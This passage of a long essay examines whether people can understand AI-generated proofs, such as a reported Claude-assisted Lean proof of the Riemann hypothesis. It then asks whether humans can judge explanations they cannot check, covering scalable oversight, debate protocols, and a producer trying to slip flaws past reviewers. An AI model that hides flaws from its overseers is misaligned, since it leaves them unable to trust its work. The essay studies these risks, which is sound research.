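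Half an hour is roughly what Thurston led us to expect when one specialist explains a proof to another, though Tao already knew the subject well and the main ideas of a proof are not the whole of it. Both Navier–Stokes projects used AI and Lean. The difference seems to be that Buckmaster still understood the plan of his proof, so there was someone to call for an explanation. Maintaining that understanding can be hard when companies are racing each other. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) relates that Buckmaster described pressure to release his results before he and Alpöge had time to turn the generated proofs into readable arguments.

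OpenAI's text may be readable. Specialists needed more than three years to write out Perelman's 68 pages in full, so the lack of a complete reading of OpenAI's 166 pages after a few months is little evidence that they are unreadable. But Bastounis and colleagues found that the text and the Lean code give different arguments, so someone who masters the text will not have understood the proof that the computer verified.

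This proof may also contain less to understand than people hope. Klainerman thinks the solutions it constructs are exceedingly complicated, physically unrealistic and probably unstable, so they teach little about real fluids. Human proofs, too, can establish a fact without making clear why it is true. Klainerman makes a similar complaint about his own field, where he and others took well over two thousand pages to prove that certain black holes are stable. He can think of no more important goal than a shorter, more conceptual proof.

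### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is now the most important example of a theorem that computers have verified and people cannot yet explain. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the points where the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that it places all these zeros, except for some that mathematicians already understood, on the line where the real part is 1/2. This gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. For instance, a standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below a million, which is 130 more than the actual 78,498. The hypothesis guarantees that the error is at most 550 at a million and grows only slightly faster than a square root.

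On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had found a proof. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, without a paper. He had guided the work to what he thought was the right starting point, but *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge admitted that he had little mastery of some of the mathematics and that he was presenting a complete argument before he had learned the subject around it. Even he could not explain all of the proof, whereas with Navier–Stokes there had been a person who could explain a closely related one.

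Alpöge's note put the written version at more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this number a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages. Alpöge added that he had worked quickly and loosely, and that most of the material would probably turn out to be unnecessary.

The checking took about a day. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct and met all four of Buzzard's criteria. The first criterion, that the formal statement is the intended one, was unusually easy to check because Lean's mathematical library already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of the checks, and his *Verification files for the Lean proof of the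 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the independent kernel nanoda accepted the complete proof in less than 28 minutes.

Another claimed proof, which appeared on the same day, shows why people might prefer a proof they cannot read to one they can. Alessandro Masullo wrote the 940-page draft without AI. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements false as printed and showed that the whole argument depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. Human referees might have taken a year or more to discover this.

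On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter version of Alpöge and Claude's proof. Accounts of its length differ because, as Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, it comes in a readable edition of about 300,000 lines and a compact edition of about 76,000. Both prove the same five theorems as the original. By 26 November, Rubinstein had checked the compact edition, and six kernels had accepted it.

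Suppose that a reader spends ten seconds on each line and works eight hours a day, 250 days a year:

| Version | Lines | Without stopping | In working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | 5.4 years | 23.6 years |
| Readable edition | 300,000 | 35 days | 104 days |
| Compact edition | 76,000 | 9 days | 26 days |

In five days, the proof's estimated reading time fell from 24 years, which nobody will spend on code, to 26 working days, which many mathematicians have spent on a hard paper. The calculation underestimates the time needed for the compact edition, because denser lines take longer to read. At 40 seconds a line, it would take as long as the readable edition. Ten seconds is also rarely enough to understand a line's purpose, even if it is enough to take in the content. A reader who finished on the twenty-sixth day would have verified the proof, more slowly and less reliably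 than nanoda, and might understand very little of it.

### What people can explain so far

Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas of the original proof, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the proof into 14 components and links them to the Lean code. It describes an argument with one hard estimate and two steps that mathematicians understand well.

The estimate concerns a running total over the primes. To find the total at a number *y*, take every prime power *n* up to *y*, and add the logarithm of its prime multiplied by *y*/*n* − 1. For *y* = 10, the prime powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the total is about 9.11. A smooth formula, *y* log *y* − (1 + γ)*y* + log 2π, where γ is about 0.577, predicts 9.09. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the gap between the total and the formula is never more than about 0.046 × √*y*, which is 0.15 in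 this case. The actual gap is only 0.02. The proof then goes roughly as follows:

1. Suitable combinations of such totals never rise much more than √*y* above their smooth formulas, throughout long stretches of numbers. One stretch might run from 10,000 to 1,000,000, and there are others as far out as anyone likes.
2. Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to the gap. A zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave that grows like *y* to the power 0.6, which would eventually break the limit in step 1. So no zero has a real part above 1/2.
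3. The zeros come in mirror pairs, so a zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6. Step 2 rules out the partner, so no zero has a real part below 1/2 either, and they all lie on the line.

A graduate student in number theory could learn the second and third steps in full. The first is not fully understood, although people can say what kind of idea is behind it. Alpöge says the argument descends from one Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov bounded the number of points by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at each one. For a given degree, more repetitions give a tighter bound. A polynomial of degree 100, for example, has at most 100 zeros, counting repetitions, so if a zero repeats ten times at every point, there are at most ten points.

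But repeated zeros depend on derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a derivative. The new proof imitates the repetitions with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested using about √*x* lifts when the total runs up to *x*, so a total up to a million would take about a thousand. Nobody has yet written out, in ordinary mathematics, why such a chain produces the limit that step 1 requires.

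The attempts to explain the proof all stop at about this point. Rubinstein wrote a 164-page draft within a day of the announcement and a 265-page draft a day later, both with the help of three AI systems. The longer draft deduces the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality, which plays the role of step 1, and two other estimates that Rubinstein proves from published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, but does not prove any of them outright. The reduction is still useful because a specialist could try to understand each hypothesis.

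McBurnett also lists Rubinstein's later 45-page outline of the shortened proof and a 73-page version that Claude drafted under the direction of Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University. Adriazola says precisely which steps he still takes on trust. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) followed on 2 December with a short derivation that begins from an average of a sum over certain primes. Holtz rewrites the remaining part in a simpler form but says that the paper does not derive the arithmetic bound it needs.

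The length of these documents doesn't show how well people understand the argument, because an AI system can produce 265 fluent pages about an argument that its human co-author only partly follows. The authors deserve credit for marking their gaps, which lets readers see whether the gaps are closing. The situation looks a little like the LANA Project's with Mochizuki's theory, except that here the kernels have confirmed that the estimate is correct, and people have been trying to understand it for only two weeks.

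### Whether anybody needs to understand it

Soon after the announcement, Kevin Buzzard said, in a remark quoted by McBurnett, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Some mathematicians see this as a reason to reject the whole approach. The Association for Human Mathematics complains in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human can reasonably claim to be responsible for such a document or even to understand it, and that Alpöge's announcement fails to advance understanding as earlier work on the problem did. This was accurate on the first day. The Association's further claim, that no mathematician can confirm with full certainty that the proof is correct, was much weaker. No human referee has ever provided full certainty, and the certification the next day made the doubt very hard to maintain.

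The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes, takes a middle position. In its September *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), the Institute said it hoped the new work would bring waves of human understanding. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) of 4 December, it accepted that a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a historic event, but called the road to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" arduous. It explained that the principles behind its prizes concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding, and that it still sees value in an unhurried evaluation.

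Verifying a proof and understanding it used to be hard to tell apart. The experts who checked Perelman's proof did so by working out what it meant, so by the time they were sure of it, they could also teach it. Verifying the proof of the Riemann hypothesis took a day, and nobody knows how long understanding it will take. Alpöge expects enormous simplifications soon. According to Torres, Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

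They may both be right, because shortening a proof is a different task from making it clear. Sernau's team cut the number of lines by a factor of more than 200 in five days, but the explanations still have a gap at the arithmetic estimate. The proof's length seems to have been only the first obstacle, and the second may be the amount of mathematics a reader has to know. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years.

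### Whether AI systems build proofs differently

If AI systems reason in ways that people find foreign, their proofs might differ measurably from human ones. To look for such a difference, the neuroscientist Tony Zador mapped five Lean proofs onto 35 fields of mathematics. AI found two of the proofs, for the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes, and people found the other three, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the Riemann proof was the broadest of the five. Its steps are spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29 percent of the links between steps join two different fields.

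This fits what mathematicians have said about AI's proofs, but the evidence is weak. A program assigned whole files to fields based on the names of the files and of the results in them, and Zador, who is not a mathematician, urges caution. The Riemann hypothesis may also need many fields whoever proves it, so the breadth may come from the problem rather than from Claude. If the result holds up, it affects which humans could follow the proof. Hardly anybody is an expert in 12 fields, but a dozen experts could divide the work.

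Zador also notes that, as far as anyone can tell so far, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. This may be the most important detail here for judging whether people could follow it, because McGinn's idea of cognitive closure requires a concept that people cannot form. A very long proof that combines familiar concepts in an unfamiliar way is a different kind of obstacle.

Euclid's *Elements*, whose geometry and arithmetic people have taught for over two thousand years, allows a more controlled comparison. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked three AI models to write their own proofs of all 465 propositions. For each proposition, the models saw the statement and everything earlier in the book, but not Euclid's proof. The researchers then compared which earlier results each proof cited, measuring similarity as the number of results both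 proofs cite divided by the number that at least one cites. If one proof cites A, B and C and another cites B, C and D, they share two of four results, so their similarity is 0.5.

The AI proofs scored about 0.68 against one another and about 0.37 against the human ones. Around 40 percent of the AI citations were to definitions, postulates and other starting points, compared with 13 percent of the human ones. In one extreme case, a proposition about proportions, the human proof cites three earlier theorems, while the AI proof cites none of them and builds its argument from the definition of proportion. Telling a model to prefer established theorems made almost no difference.

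Li and colleagues call this "building from the ground up" and suggest that it makes AI's proofs harder to read, since a reader has to follow more steps and remember things from further back. This is plausible, but they did not test it on readers. The difference is also probably smaller than it looks in this comparison. The figure of 0.68 comes from three runs of the same model, which are likely to resemble each other. All the human proofs come from a single book, so some of the gap may be particular to Euclid rather than true of people in general. Euclid also tends not to mention the definitions he uses, while the models were told to list everything they used.

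The researchers' own classification supports a more modest conclusion, since the first model followed Euclid's path at a different level of detail in about 68 percent of cases and took a different route in 27 percent. Of two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 took a different route for 34 of the 465 propositions (7 percent) and GPT-6 Astra for 161 (35 percent), so the models don't seem to be moving steadily away from human ways of proving things. When the routes differed, Euclid's proof still depended indirectly on about half of the extra results that the AI proofs cited.

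Mathematicians find proofs like these tedious, but a beginner who doesn't know the later theorems might find them easier. Euclid's geometry is much more elementary than theta lifts, though, and nobody has done a similar study of research mathematics.

The way companies train their models may matter more in the long run than any style the models naturally have. Gamburd points out that training in mathematics rewards a model when the proof checker accepts its work, whether or not people can read the proof. He expects machines to produce proofs so long and tangled that no one could understand them in a lifetime. The original version of the Riemann proof was arguably already one of these, but it took only five days and a request for something shorter to get a version that a person could finish.

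### What each view predicts

Those who think checking a proof is enough believe the important event has already happened. Mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, or the generalised version that Alpöge and Claude also proved. On 21 November they could delete that assumption. One example is a test for whether a number *n* is prime, which Gary Miller devised in 1976. It does a quick calculation for each whole number from 2 up to 2(log *n*)², which is about 106,000 calculations if *n* has a hundred digits. If the generalised hypothesis holds, any *n* that is not prime will fail at least one of them. People can now rely on Miller's test without knowing anything about theta lifts.

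On this view, people will also do without understanding where it once seemed necessary. Understanding a proof helps mathematicians adapt it. But McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to families of other number systems, though its formal proof assumes three published theorems. If machines can adapt each other's proofs, mathematicians may get the new theorems they want without learning why the first one holds.

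Deutsch's view implies that explanations will replace Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses one by one. The chain of lifts should come to look natural, perhaps because somebody invents a concept that condenses a thousand steps into one, as the word "group" condensed Galois's long phrases. Eventually, there should be a graduate course on the proof. Deutsch sets no deadline, but his view will be harder to believe if the list of unexplained steps is as long in 2036 as it is now, despite the efforts of able people with excellent AI tutors.

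McGinn and Chomsky can accept that people may eventually understand this proof, since Claude learned its mathematics from people. Their view would gain support if someone shortened the proof to fifty pages that any number theorist could verify line by line, but the best number theorists still could not say why the estimate holds after decades.

Telling these outcomes apart requires a test of whether someone understands the proof or has only read a good summary. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that has the same kind of mirror symmetry as the zeta function but also has zeros off the line, so the proof must fail somewhere for their function. Part of the reason is easy to explain. Unlike the zeta function, theirs cannot be written as a product over the primes, so there is no suitable sum over primes to bound. It is harder to explain why the chain needs about √*x*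 lifts and what would go wrong with half as many. Someone who could do that without consulting Claude, and then prove a new case by hand, would have understood the step that nobody can yet explain.

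## Limits set by memory, time and the length of arguments

Someone working through a very long proof can write it all down but can think about only a few parts at once. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated that people can hold about seven items in mind. Cowan (2000) argued in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* that the real limit averages about four.

Miller's figure was higher because people group items. Few people could repeat the letters *fbicbsibmirs* after one hearing, but someone who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has only four things to remember. Cowan calls each of these a chunk, a set of concepts with strong links to one another and much weaker links to anything else in mind at the time. To measure the limit, experimenters have to stop people from forming new chunks. They show too many items at once, use the same items on every trial, or make people repeat a single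 word so that they cannot rehearse. Very different tasks then produce similar results. Cowan lists seven rival views, including that the limit comes from memories fading with time rather than from a fixed capacity, and that each kind of material has its own limit, but whichever view is right, people can think about only a small number of unrelated things at once.

### Four variables, then five

Remembering four letters is easier than understanding how four things affect one another. The psychologist Graeme Halford and his colleagues tested this kind of understanding in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They gave 30 academics bar graphs of made-up data and asked them to complete sentences describing the graphs.

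Some of the graphs were about cakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people give fresh chocolate cake 6 points and frozen chocolate cake 5, but fresh carrot cake 8 and frozen carrot cake 4. Freshness adds 1 point for chocolate and 4 for carrot, a difference of 3 points. This is a two-way interaction, because the effect of freshness depends on the flavour. If the difference shrinks to 1 point when the cakes have no icing, there is a three-way interaction. Each new variable doubles the number of bars and adds another layer of comparison. The reader cannot leave out any variable, because the answer depends on all of them together.

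In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), academics were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on five-way interactions. One comment on the four-way problems was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". The main comparisons kept the number of bars and the amount of text about equal, for example by setting two two-way problems against one three-way problem, so the drop was probably not due just to having more to read.

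Mathematicians prove theorems about five-dimensional spaces all the time, so Halford went too far when he concluded that people could not understand a world with five dimensions. Anyone with a pencil can work out a five-way interaction by reducing 32 bars to a single number in 31 subtractions. But the person who gets the number may have no idea how the five variables interact, much like the child with the counters. Halford also warned that overloaded people may switch to a simpler version of the task and leave something out, which seems more important here. Someone listening to a machine's explanation could do the same and still think they had understood it.

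Nothing suggests that minds in general are limited to relating four things at a time. *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* reports that most two-year-olds can relate two things at a time, most five-year-olds three, and young adults four. A child has to relate three people to see that Ann is taller than Carl because Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Carl. On this account, a typical two-year-old cannot follow the argument however patiently somebody explains it. Children also gain language and knowledge as they grow, so memory does not explain the whole difference. Still, if being able to relate four things instead of two matters this much, being able to relate twenty might matter too.

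### Packing many things into one

Experts get around the limit by forming bigger chunks. William Chase and Herbert Simon reported in 1973 that a chess master who saw a position from a real game for five seconds could place about 16 pieces correctly from memory, while a beginner could place about 4. The master's advantage almost disappeared when the pieces were arranged at random, because random positions contain few of the patterns the master had learned through practice.

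Chunking also hides how the parts of an idea are related. *Planning Following Stroke* uses the example of velocity, which is distance divided by time. A needle on a dial shows velocity as a single quantity, which is all a driver usually needs. But the needle does not show how the velocity would change if the same journey took twice as long. To work that out, the driver has to unpack the chunk and think about velocity, distance and time together. Likewise, a mathematician can treat a hundred-page argument as one step, but not when understanding why it fits the next step requires the details of both.

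People can also divide a problem into pieces and deal with them one at a time, which works well if the pieces hardly affect each other. Halford's graphs were meant to prevent this, so they seem to have the kind of structure that nobody could reduce to a few chunks.

With the right concept, though, even a structure like that can become easy. For example, a lamp could have five switches, wired so that flicking any one of them always turns the lamp on or off. You can't work out whether the lamp is on from the positions of only four switches, so this is a pure five-way interaction. A graph of all 32 settings would look impossible to follow. But the lamp is on exactly when an odd number of switches are up, and anyone who knows what an odd number is can remember that rule, which would also work for 500 switches.

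### What a missing concept can cost

Logicians can show how much the right concept shortens an argument. First-order arithmetic makes statements about numbers. Second-order arithmetic can also talk about collections of numbers, third-order arithmetic about collections of collections, and so on. In 1936 Gödel announced his speed-up theorem, which says that moving up one level can shorten proofs by more than any amount a computer could calculate in advance. As *Some more curious inferences* (Ketland, 2005) explains, this means roughly that for any computable function, such as 2ⁿ, there are infinitely many statements whose shortest proof at the higher level has some length *n*, while every proof at the lower level is longer than 2ⁿ. If the shortest higher-level proof of such a statement had 1,000 symbols, every lower-level proof would have more symbols than there are atoms in the visible universe.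 According to an abstract on PhilArchive, Samuel Buss gave the first publicly known proof of Gödel's claim in 1994.

The American philosopher George Boolos found a concrete example in 1987, which Ketland (2025), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, sets out in full. It has five premises, and with dominoes in place of Boolos's abstract property they are:

1. *f*(*n*, 1) = 2 for every *n*.
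2. *f*(1, *x* + 1) = *f*(1, *x*) + 2.
3. *f*(*n* + 1, *x* + 1) = *f*(*n*, *f*(*n* + 1, *x*)).
4. Domino 1 falls.
5. Whenever a domino falls, the next one falls.

The conclusion is that domino number *f*(5, 5) falls. The first three premises make *f* grow absurdly fast:

| | *x* = 1 | *x* = 2 | *x* = 3 | *x* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f*(1, *x*) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| *f*(2, *x*) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
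| *f*(3, *x*) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| *f*(4, *x*) | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | a stack of 65,536 twos |

A stack of four twos, 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, is 65,536. A stack of five is a number with 19,729 digits. The number in the bottom corner has 65,536 twos in its stack, and *f*(5, 5) is far bigger.

In first-order logic, the proof roughly has to use premise 5 once for every domino on the way to domino *f*(5, 5). Boolos proved that any such proof in a standard system contains at least as many symbols as the number in the bottom corner of the table. He called writing one out "well beyond the bounds of physical possibility" for any creature or device.

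Most readers will object that obviously all the dominoes fall. They are using mathematical induction, the principle that whatever is true of 1, and passes from each number to the next, is true of every number. The premises do not include this principle. Benzmüller and Kerber, in *A Lost Proof*, point out that with it the proof would take two steps. Boolos's short proof gets the same effect by talking about collections:

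1. Call a collection inductive if it contains 1 and also contains the successor of everything in it. Let *N* be the collection of things that belong to every inductive collection.
2. By premises 4 and 5, the dominoes that fall form an inductive collection. So everything in *N* falls.
3. *N* contains 1, and therefore 2, 3, 4 and 5.
4. If *x* is in *N*, so is *f*(1, *x*), because these values start at 2 and go up in twos.
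5. Suppose that *f*(*n*, *x*) is in *N* for every *x* in *N*. Then the same is true of *f*(*n* + 1, *x*), because its values start at 2 and each later one is *f*(*n*, *y*) for some *y* already in *N*.
6. So *f*(5, 5) is in *N*, and that domino falls.

Even with every detail filled in, this proof takes no more than a page or two. So a truth may be within human reach even if one of its proofs is too long to follow. People take smaller shortcuts of this kind every day. For example, if 100 people in a room each live in one of 99 houses, two of them must share a house. Ketland found that people with no mathematical training think inferences like this are obvious, though a first-order proof that never mentions numbers or sets would probably need over 100 million symbols.

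But creatures who could not form the concept of "every collection" would never finish a proof about Boolos's domino, even with perfect logic and all the paper in the universe. The extra memory and time that Deutsch promises would not help them. This is probably the clearest illustration of how McGinn's cognitive closure could limit people. A superintelligence with a concept that people cannot form might prove in a page what would take them longer than the universe will last.

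Students learn induction in a few lessons, so the example does not show that any concept is beyond human understanding. Benzmüller and Kerber say that somebody who does not know induction has almost no chance of inventing Boolos's trick, but following it once it is explained is a different task. They also thought that no computer program of the time could find the short proof by itself. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2025) have since got the proof assistant Isabelle to prove the conclusion automatically, once a person has supplied one or two definitions. Nearly all the difficulty was in those definitions, which a teacher can pass on.

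Stronger formal systems also usually assume that more things exist. Almost every mathematician accepts that collections of numbers exist, but a machine might offer a very short proof based on a new axiom that people understand without having any reason to believe it. They could then follow every step and still not know whether to accept the result.

### When there is no short explanation

If the electrician in the lamp example had instead tossed a coin for each of the 32 settings to decide whether the lamp would be on, there would probably be no rule to learn, only the list. The mathematical idea behind this is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of symbols. A string is incompressible if no program much shorter than the string can produce it.

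Most strings are incompressible, as counting shows. Suppose 20 switches control a lamp, and a list records whether the lamp is on or off for each of their 1,048,576 settings. Each program can produce only one list, and there are so few programs at least 20 bits shorter than the list that they can produce fewer than one in 500,000 of the possible lists. (Changing the programming language changes the lengths only by a fixed amount.) Being cleverer does not create more short programs. A superintelligence could memorise an incompressible list and answer any question about the lamp, but it could not explain the lamp briefly to anyone, including another superintelligence.

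Zador suggests that the feeling of understanding comes from compression, from having a theory small enough to run in one's head. If so, nobody could understand the coin-tossed lamp. But it is hard to be sure that something cannot be compressed. No general method can find the shortest program for a string, and any given set of axioms can prove strings incompressible only up to a certain length. A machine therefore usually could not prove to people that a long, random-looking list had no hidden rule.

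A mathematical statement can be short even when every proof of it is long. For example, if you colour each whole number from 1 to 7,825 red or blue, some Pythagorean triple will be all one colour. A short program could confirm this by trying every colouring, although it would take far longer than the age of the universe, so the fact is simple by Kolmogorov's measure. But there may be no way to prove it without going through an enormous number of cases.

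### The 200-terabyte proof, ten years on

Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, turned the claim into a huge logic puzzle in which each number is red or blue and each triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, must contain both colours. They removed triples that could not affect the answer, which left 3,745 numbers. Swapping red and blue changes nothing, so they could fix the colour of 2,520, the number that occurs in the most triples. One program then split the puzzle into a million cases, choosing numbers whose colours settled as much as possible. Another split each case further and showed that it was impossible. This took about two days on 800 processor cores.

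They described proofs of this kind as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view. Reading this one would take 10 billion years, according to the news report *Longest maths proof would take 10 billion years to read* (2016). But computers can check it. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports that a formally verified checker processed all million cases of a rebuilt version, using 2,608 days of computing.

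No property of the number 7,825 suggests a better explanation. It belongs to seven triples, including 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825², but the blog post *how hard really is sat* (2016) notes that several numbers just before and after it also belong to many triples, and calls it a tipping point more than a barrier. In *Everything's Bigger in Texas*, Heule thought there might be no proof shorter than a terabyte. He criticised the persistent assumption that every result of this kind has a compact proof.

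That assumption has since proved half right in this case. *A new proof of two-color partition regularity of Pythagorean triples* (Leng, 2026) gives a short proof, found by ChatGPT Astra, that if *all* the whole numbers are coloured red or blue, some Pythagorean triple is all one colour. The main idea is simple. The proof counts red as 1 and blue as −1, multiplies the colours of each pair in a triple, and adds the three products. If 3 and 4 are red and 5 is blue, this gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Any triple with both colours gives −1, and a triple of one colour gives 3. If no triple were all one colour, the average over any family of triples would therefore be −1. But the proof uses a family for which earlier theorems show that each of the three products has an average of at least 0. The average of their sum must then also be at least 0, which is a contradiction.

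For ten years, the computer search was the only reason to believe that the colouring must eventually fail. Heule wrote that nobody would have known this without it. A specialist can now read a proof of why the colouring fails, so the size of one proof is weak evidence that no short one exists. But Leng's proof doesn't establish the number at which the colouring fails. The figure of 7,825 still depends on the computation and may always depend on it.

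The short proof is also not easy to extend. Leng had first asked ChatGPT about any finite number of colours, and after ten hours it had neither proved nor disproved the claim. *Pythagorean pairs in boxes of prime powers* (2026) lists the case of three or more colours as open.

### Which failures are human ones

If people still do not understand a superintelligence's best explanation, one possible reason is that no short explanation exists for anyone, as with the coin-tossed lamp and maybe the number 7,825. The machine would reach the answer sooner and could keep far more cases in memory, but it would have no explanation that people lack. Where a proof checker can check the result, people are then in much the same position as the machine.

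A second possibility is that a compact explanation exists but requires holding more in mind at once than a human can. Imagine an economic plan in which a tax works only if wages, rents, interest rates, migration and exports all respond in certain ways, and each response depends on the others. A mind that could hold twenty variables at once might see directly that the plan works. People could check the effects one at a time and never see why they fit together. Dividing the work wouldn't solve this, because someone would still have to put the pieces together. People might find a concept that simplifies the plan as odd numbers simplify the lamp, but it is unclear how often such concepts exist. Nobody has yet produced an explanation that a stronger mind can use and that people provably cannot pack into a few chunks.

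An explanation might also have manageable parts but take more than a lifetime to learn. Someone who masters five pages of new mathematics a day, 250 days a year for 50 years, will cover 62,500 pages. That is about the length Alpöge gave for the original proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a superintelligence might have theories a hundred times as long. A longer life or a better textbook would help, and so would dividing the subject among specialists, if they are willing to trust each other.

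People differ from a superintelligence only in their limits on memory and time, and teachers could often tell which limit was holding a learner back. Learners who need more time understand each part of an argument when they reach it, and can use it later without relearning it. If the limit is memory, they keep losing one part whenever they pick up another, as Halford's academics did with the fourth variable. More years of study will help these learners only if somebody finds a better way to condense the argument.

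## Whether people can judge explanations that no proof checker can test

No proof checker can test a superintelligence's answer about whether a drug is safe, a tax would raise wages or a treaty would hold. Unless people can wait to see whether the answer was right, they have to judge the explanation that comes with it. Researchers disagree about whether judging an explanation is easier than working out the answer oneself.

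### Whether judging is easier than producing

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that judging work is usually easier than doing it. His plan depended on this, because he wanted AI systems to do most of the research into making AI safe while people judged the results. Sports fans, for example, can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can compare phones they could never build. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, adds that engineers need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but people can quickly check whether the site works.

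Leike's best figures come from NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, and its four reviews take about 12 hours in all. When two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77 percent of the time. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 percent of the time. At that acceptance rate, committees with 77 percent agreement would still each reject 46 percent of the papers that the other accepted. Agreement also doesn't show that they picked the right papers. Still, Leike claims only that reviewers get some real information for about a hundredth of the effort of writing the paper, and the figures support that.

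*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives a counterexample from computer science to the slogan that checking a solution is easier than finding one. Anybody can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Wentworth thinks the slogan seems true because people have in mind problems whose solutions are easy to check.

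Several readers found the counterexample unfair because someone who orders a program that stops can reject any program that comes without a simple proof. Another reader suggested numbers that are the product of two primes, which are easy to make and hard to recognise. But whoever makes such a number can supply the factors, as Cole did. A producer who wants people to be able to check the work can often make checking easy.

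Wentworth worries most about a producer who wants reviewers to miss problems. He wrote that reviewers manage because they don't have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper if missing a problem meant death. A critic replied that nobody would then be competent to write a paper either, and that people could get a second AI system to look for flaws, since a flaw is easy to confirm once somebody points it out. The critic had looked at entries from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had shown them where to look. Leike says in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, that bugs are also easy to confirm once pointed out.

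The critic's reply works only if the second system finds every serious flaw because, as another reader objected, fixing reported flaws one by one never shows that none are left. Wentworth added that people would mostly miss the flaws they couldn't recognise, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he traces much of his disagreement with the AI researcher Paul Christiano to whether checking is generally easy. If it is, people can safely delegate work to machines.

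Judging a plan can be hard even when nobody is trying to deceive. Companies often test a change to a website by showing the old version to some visitors and the new one to others. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports that 15 practitioners, each with at least two years' experience of such tests, predicted the results of 50 of them. They were right 48.5 percent of the time, and a majority vote got 24 of the 50. Their most confident predictions were no better. Producing good changes is hard too, since only 10 to 20 percent of the changes that experts test at Google and Bing improve the main measure they target. Nobody gave the practitioners an argument for either version, so the result shows only how little people can tell by looking at a plan. Running the test shows which version works better, but Leike himself called it an open question how much easier judging is than producing when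 people get no feedback from the world.

### How a debate can turn on one fact

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using the second AI system in a debate. The two systems argue opposite sides so that a weaker judge can pick the true one, and training rewards whichever side wins. The three researchers hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

The debaters keep breaking the disputed claim into smaller ones until the judge can settle one directly. Suppose a system called Alice advises a town that a new bus route would make a profit, and a system called Bob disagrees:

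1. Alice predicts 2,000 passengers a day, an average fare of $3 and running costs of $2 million a year. The fares would bring in $2.19 million.
2. Bob disputes the number of passengers.
3. Alice says that 1,200 would come from the railway station and 800 from the hospital.
4. Bob disputes the 800.
5. Alice cites a count of people waiting outside the hospital during one week in March.
6. Bob says that another route was closed that week, so its passengers were waiting there too.
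7. The judge looks up the dates of the closure.

The judge has checked only one date, not the whole plan. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least one of the claims supporting it must be false, and Bob can trace the error to a claim the judge can check. Bob can also dispute whether Alice has listed all the costs. If every claim rests on ten smaller ones, six rounds are enough to narrow a conclusion that depends on a million facts to a single fact. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that, with ideal debaters, a judge can settle problems far too hard to solve alone, much as the verifier does in an interactive proof.

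### A flaw that neither side can find

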